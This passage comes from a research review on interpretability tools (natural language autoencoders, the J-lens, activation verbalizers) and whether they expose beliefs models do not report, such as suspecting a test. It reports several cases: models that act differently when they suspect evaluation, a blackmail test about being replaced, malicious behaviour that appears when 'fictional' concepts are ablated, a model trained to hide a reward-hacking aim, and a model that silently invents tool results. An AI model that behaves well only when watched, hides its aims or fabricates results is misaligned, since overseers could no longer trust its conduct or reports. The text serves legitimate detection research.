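| Ended a couplet with "rabbit" | It had planned the rhyme by the end of the first line | Steering towards "mouse" changed the rhyme about half the time |
| Gave an even number when asked for an odd one, after a prompt that promised a reward for even numbers | It knew that even numbers earned the reward | Steering from "reward" towards "penalty" produced more odd numbers than random steering did |

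The steering in the last two rows starts from an edited explanation. The researchers change some of its words, run the reconstructor on both versions, and subtract one result from the other:

Δ = state rebuilt from the edited text − state rebuilt from the original text

They then add Δ, scaled to a chosen length, to the target model's hidden state at one token.

The faulty training data are the best corroboration, because their existence doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the hidden states. The steering results are weaker evidence. The edited explanations of the couplet contained the word "mouse", so the edit may only have made that word more likely. The edit that changed only "reward" to "penalty" avoids this problem, but the model's choice of number in that test depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers apparently could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's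 public interface.

The position of a statement can also affect how it should be interpreted. In the calculator case, references to deception appeared only at the token where the model misreported the result, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found in *Would this change your answer?* that Claude Opus could guess the explanations in the first three rows, and in a fourth published case, from a description of the behaviour alone. The autoencoder may have pointed to the right causes, but an investigator might have thought of them without it.

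### False statements in the explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the explanations often make false claims about the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Broad themes were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this pattern was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The researchers advise reading the explanations for their themes.

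In the Claude models studied, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. By contrast, in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that as training continued in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, the explanations became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also contained more unsupported details.

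All these error rates are for claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Nobody has a comparable error rate for claims about what the model believes.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a good reconstruction shows that the explanation contains enough information to identify the hidden state, but not that the explanation describes it correctly. Suppose a model has only two hidden states, (1, 0) when it believes it is in a test and (0, 1) when it believes it is talking to a real user. The verbalizer writes "real user" for the first state and "test" for the second, and the reconstructor learns to turn "real user" back into (1, 0) and "test" back into (0, 1). The FVE is 1 even though both explanations are false.

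Anthropic's researchers looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. These changes barely worsened the reconstructions, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. These tests would not expose the mistake in the two-state example, because "real user" would still be wrong after translation.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found codes of this second sort in small autoencoders trained on artificial texts, where the correct description of every hidden state was known. In all five standard training runs, the reconstructor came to depend on false statements. A reconstructor trained separately mostly ignored them, so the code was private to each pair trained together.

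Dingeto also audited a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. For each specific claim in an explanation, the test changes that claim alone and measures how much worse the reconstruction gets:

dependence on a claim = r(original explanation) − r(explanation with the claim changed)

Here r is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than a mismatched explanation would produce. The original explanations scored 0.84, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims changed the score by more than 0.05. The score stayed high after paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it depended on the gist of the explanation and very little on particular facts.

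The 2% is a lower bound. In a control with a topic that the hidden state did encode, the test detected the topic only 28% of the time. If the test misses specific claims equally often, the true share would be about 7.5%, which is still small. Probes recovered specific facts about a third as well as they recovered the gist, so many of those facts were probably missing from the hidden state.

This criticism does not rule out the claim that a model believes it is in a test, because such a belief could be part of the gist. But the gist of a hidden state may be little more than the gist of the prompt.

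Two proposed remedies improve accuracy for claims that researchers can check, but neither supplies true labels for a belief the model does not report. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, rewarded true claims and penalized false ones during a short final stage of training. This made the explanations substantially more accurate about the text, whereas using the same method throughout training had made them vague. Dingeto instead trained the target model to keep chosen facts decodable, so that a probe could check what the verbalizer wrote. In a small Pythia model, the probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without this training. However, patching the hidden state barely changed the model's behaviour, so a fact could pass the check without the model using it.

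### Whether the explanations add anything to the prompt

A verbalizer is a language model, so it may infer the prompt from the hidden state and then answer from its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two earlier methods. One trains a verbalizer to answer questions about hidden states, and the other, Patchscopes, inserts a hidden state into the computation of a model with no extra training for the task. A typical question was what currency is used in a country mentioned in the prompt. The comparison model received the prompt and the question but no hidden states.

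| Method | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy, Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained verbalizer | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Prompt and question only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Success on these questions is therefore no evidence that a verbalizer reveals anything about the target model beyond its input.

Li and colleagues then trained the target model on biographies of invented people with invented attributes, which the verbalizer had never seen. Both methods scored zero on all six attributes. This result is not conclusive, because the answers were made-up words the verbalizer would have had trouble producing, and in a related experiment a probe recovered the attributes only 18% to 38% of the time.

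The reverse experiment is stronger evidence. When only the verbalizer had learned about the invented people, it gave the "right" attributes 12% to 50% of the time, depending on the attribute and the method. The target model did not know these attributes, so a faithful description of its hidden states should not have included them.

Unlike these methods, natural language autoencoders take no question, so the verbalizer has less to guess from. But they may have a similar weakness. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports Anurin's finding that released autoencoders largely summarize their input. When one model's reconstructor used another model's explanations, it lost roughly 20% to 60% of the gain from the main stage of training. If the explanations mostly described something specific to one model, they should have transferred much less well.

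Bazzani and Mossing provide some contrary evidence. They asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age group, the period when a book was written, or an essayist's native language. It answered either from the text itself or from explanations of a few of its own hidden states while it read the text. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of each question, it was more accurate when it used the explanations than when it used the text. The explanations evidently contained information that the model had computed but did not report when asked.

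But the text contained the same information, and Claude Opus 4.8 inferred it from the text much better than Qwen did. Any claim that an explanation reveals something hidden therefore requires comparing the explanation with what a capable reader can infer from the prompt.

### Indirect checks

A belief that a model doesn't report should still have other consequences. The table lists three ways to look for them, using the belief that the model is being tested as an example.

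| Check | What the claim predicts | What a success leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Make the situation look more or less like a test | The internal measure and the model's conduct both change | The new wording may have changed the conduct for another reason |
| Suppress or strengthen the state while the prompt stays the same | The conduct changes | The edit may have disturbed something else |
| Apply the method to a model with a trait that researchers planted | The method finds the trait | Planted traits may be easier to find than natural ones |

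Only the first two test the belief in the model that researchers care about. The last one tests the method, with the advantage that the right answer is known.

### Changing how much a situation looks like a test

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will resort to blackmail after learning that an engineer named Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 declined without mentioning any suspicion, but the autoencoder's explanation included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

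To find out whether such phrases track a real belief, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the autoencoder to 16 evaluations from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. They took 50 random tokens from the responses in each conversation and obtained an explanation for each. Another model judged whether each explanation showed awareness of a test. It agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations they had graded by hand. The researchers counted the tested model as aware in a conversation if at least one explanation was judged to show awareness.

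| What changed | Share of conversations counted as aware |
|---|---|
| Evaluations compared with ordinary use | Above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, against 4% (2 of 50) for coding sessions inside Anthropic |
| Steering towards or away from being in a test | Rose or fell as predicted on all six evaluations |
| Prompts rewritten to look more realistic | Equal or lower on all 11 evaluations, with several differences within the noise |

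In seven of the ten evaluations above 5%, the model's output never included a statement that it might be in a test. A search of the output would therefore have missed what the autoencoder detected.

However, the 5% threshold is weak. With 2 positives in 50 coding sessions, the 95% confidence interval for the background rate runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation just above 5% may not differ from ordinary use. The counting rule also magnifies small differences in the false positive rate. If each explanation has an independent 0.1% chance of a false positive, about 5% of conversations will count as aware; at 1%, about 39% will. The researchers say the measure is useful for comparing conditions but not for estimating how strongly the model believes anything.

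The autoencoder can also miss awareness of being tested. In the blackmail test, the model mentioned the possibility of a test more often than the autoencoder detected it. Sampling only 50 tokens from thousands explains part of the gap, but even the explanations for tokens next to the model's own remark did not mention a test.

A more basic problem is that the judge counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness (GPQA is a well-known set of hard science questions). A model can recognize the style of a question without believing that anyone is testing it, since ordinary users also ask exam questions. If the verbalizer mainly summarizes the prompt, its explanations should mention tests more often for evaluations than for realistic rewrites, whatever the model believes.

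Steering is a better control because it leaves the prompt unchanged. But it adds a direction for "this is a test" to the same hidden states that the verbalizer reads. The result shows that the verbalizer can detect this direction, but not how the direction relates to a belief that guides the model's behaviour.

If Claude declines to blackmail Kyle only because it suspects a test, a more convincing version of the scenario should both lower its measured awareness of being tested and increase blackmail. If awareness falls and Claude still declines, its suspicion, even if real, was probably not why it declined. These three comparisons measured awareness but did not test whether blackmail increased.

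Karvonen and colleagues tested whether internal methods help predict changes in a model's behaviour, using ordinary behaviours whose causes can be checked. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of the function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. The parameter names caused the error, which appeared in only 1 of 30 responses when the researchers renamed the parameters to a and b.

They collected many such cases and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change the behaviour. A change counted as effective if the behaviour's frequency shifted by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it shifted by at most 15. Claude always had access to the conversation, and in some runs it could also use a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or a model trained to answer questions about hidden states.

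None of these tools improved the predictions. This held when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and when Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimizing how each tool was used. The explanations usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the effective changes.

This experiment did not include evaluation awareness, and some of the changes may have been impossible to predict without trying them. It is still a reason for caution about the blackmail case, because an autoencoder may correctly find that a model has noticed signs of a test without showing whether this affected what the model did.

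### Changing the state and measuring conduct

Gurnee and colleagues connect unreported states to behavior more directly in their July 2026 paper on a "global workspace". The term comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when the brain broadcasts it to many specialized processes. They propose that language models have a small set of internal representations with a similar function. They take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

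They find these representations with the J-lens, the same measure of average effects on the output that Shone and Dunlap applied to neurons. For a single hidden state, it gives a ranked list of words that the model is poised to say, including words it never writes. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect, it wrote only the numbers. In its middle layers, the J-lens also found "halfway" and "done", which track its progress, and words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness".

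An average effect on possible future words does not establish that the model is using a concept now, so the researchers also edit the model's hidden state, for example by swapping two concepts. Suppose a hidden state has a component of 3 along the direction for one word and 0 along the direction for another, and the two directions are at right angles. The edit changes these components to 0 and 3 and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. If the model was reasoning with the first concept, its answer should change to fit the second.

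Researchers can also suppress these representations. When they suppressed the whole set, the model still wrote fluently and processed its input correctly, but it did poorly on complex reasoning. This fits the proposal that models use the same representations for silent reasoning and for speech.

In safety evaluations, the lens sometimes detected "fake" and "fictional" in the model's hidden states. Ablating these representations could bring out malicious behaviour that had otherwise stayed hidden. This is a much better test than checking whether two internal measures agree, because it connects a specific unreported state to the model's behaviour while the prompt stays the same.

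If removing the concept "fictional" leads a model to make bad decisions, the model may have been behaving well for the sake of a test, or it may need the concept to judge evidence and consequences in general. Ablating other concepts of similar strength would help to distinguish these explanations, as would measuring the effect on tasks where being in a test makes no difference. A null result would also be hard to interpret, for the same reasons as in other editing experiments. The J-lens finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so a belief that takes a phrase to express could survive the ablation.

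Gurnee and colleagues also tested their account by adding representations through training. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in uninterrupted conversations, although the training had not covered that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its hidden states in those conversations, and ablating them removed most of the improvement. The researchers had predicted both the internal change and its effect on behaviour, which, together with the ablation result, makes a coincidence unlikely.

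### Models with a planted trait

Researchers have a ground truth for a planted trait, which they lack for natural beliefs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to have a hidden aim. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by the reward models that developers use to train assistants, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide why.

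An AI agent then investigated the model. It succeeded if its report established that the model knew of the biases as a documented phenomenon, and didn't merely list odd behaviours. The researchers compared several sets of tools:

| What the agent could search | Effect of adding the natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|
| No training data | The agent could find the root cause, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible |
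| All the training data | It found the root cause more often |
| Only the first stage of the training data | No benefit, because a simple search already found the invented study |

Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help with any of these sets. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found explanations that described this as a known bias of reward models. The autoencoder's training texts did not include the invented study, but both halves of the autoencoder started as copies of the model that had learned about the study.

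The autoencoder helped the agent connect odd behaviours to their common cause, but the agent did not find significantly more behaviours with it. The output of an autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but never reward models, so an auditor who chose that layer would have missed the cause.

The J-lens passed similar tests. Gurnee and colleagues used it to find the words "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit such biases, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model inclined to write malicious code.

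These successes may exaggerate how well the methods work on ordinary models. In October 2025, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, warned that training a model on a narrow subject leaves signs of it almost everywhere. They studied 33 models with planted traits, based on seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their method runs each model and its original on 10,000 random texts and averages the difference in hidden states at each of the first five tokens:

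difference = average of (hidden state after training − hidden state before training)

The texts were unrelated to the planted trait, but the difference often revealed it. For a model trained to love cats, words related to the difference included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and steering with the difference made the model respond to a request for a joke about a barista with text about cats. Compared with an AI agent that could only talk to the models, one that also had access to these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

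Minder and colleagues suspect that the models overfit to what all their training examples had in common. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, but it sometimes stopped the model from learning the trait properly.

Their method needs the original model for comparison, while the autoencoder and the J-lens do not. But the same traces can make those tools look better too. For example, some models are trained to keep a word secret, and Karvonen and colleagues describe successfully finding it by looking at the token where the assistant's reply begins and picking out concepts that appear nowhere in the conversation. Similar strategies work on models trained to exploit reward-model biases.

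A model usually suspects a test because of something in the conversation, such as an implausible email or an exam-style question. So there may be no out-of-place concept to find, and an investigator has to show that the model drew a conclusion from these details and acted on it. This difference from planted traits could explain why the tools succeed on those traits but did not help Karvonen and colleagues predict ordinary behaviour.

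Bazzani and Mossing built tests from behaviour that nobody had trained into the model. In one, Qwen3-8B has to look up a fact with a broken tool and sometimes invents a result without saying so. The researchers know the result is false, and some of the autoencoder's explanations contained phrases such as "mock license records". The scores varied too much between training runs to compare versions of the autoencoder.

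In another test, researchers show the model 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. If the model gets the last question wrong, they remove the mark and ask again to see whether the mark caused the error. A judge then has to determine from the autoencoder's explanation whether it did. Scores rose early in training but did not improve after the first 100 of 500 steps. Changes that made the autoencoder better at other tasks did not raise them either. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a hidden state may contain little information about what the model would have done in a different situation. If so, rerunning the model with a changed prompt may be the only way to find out.
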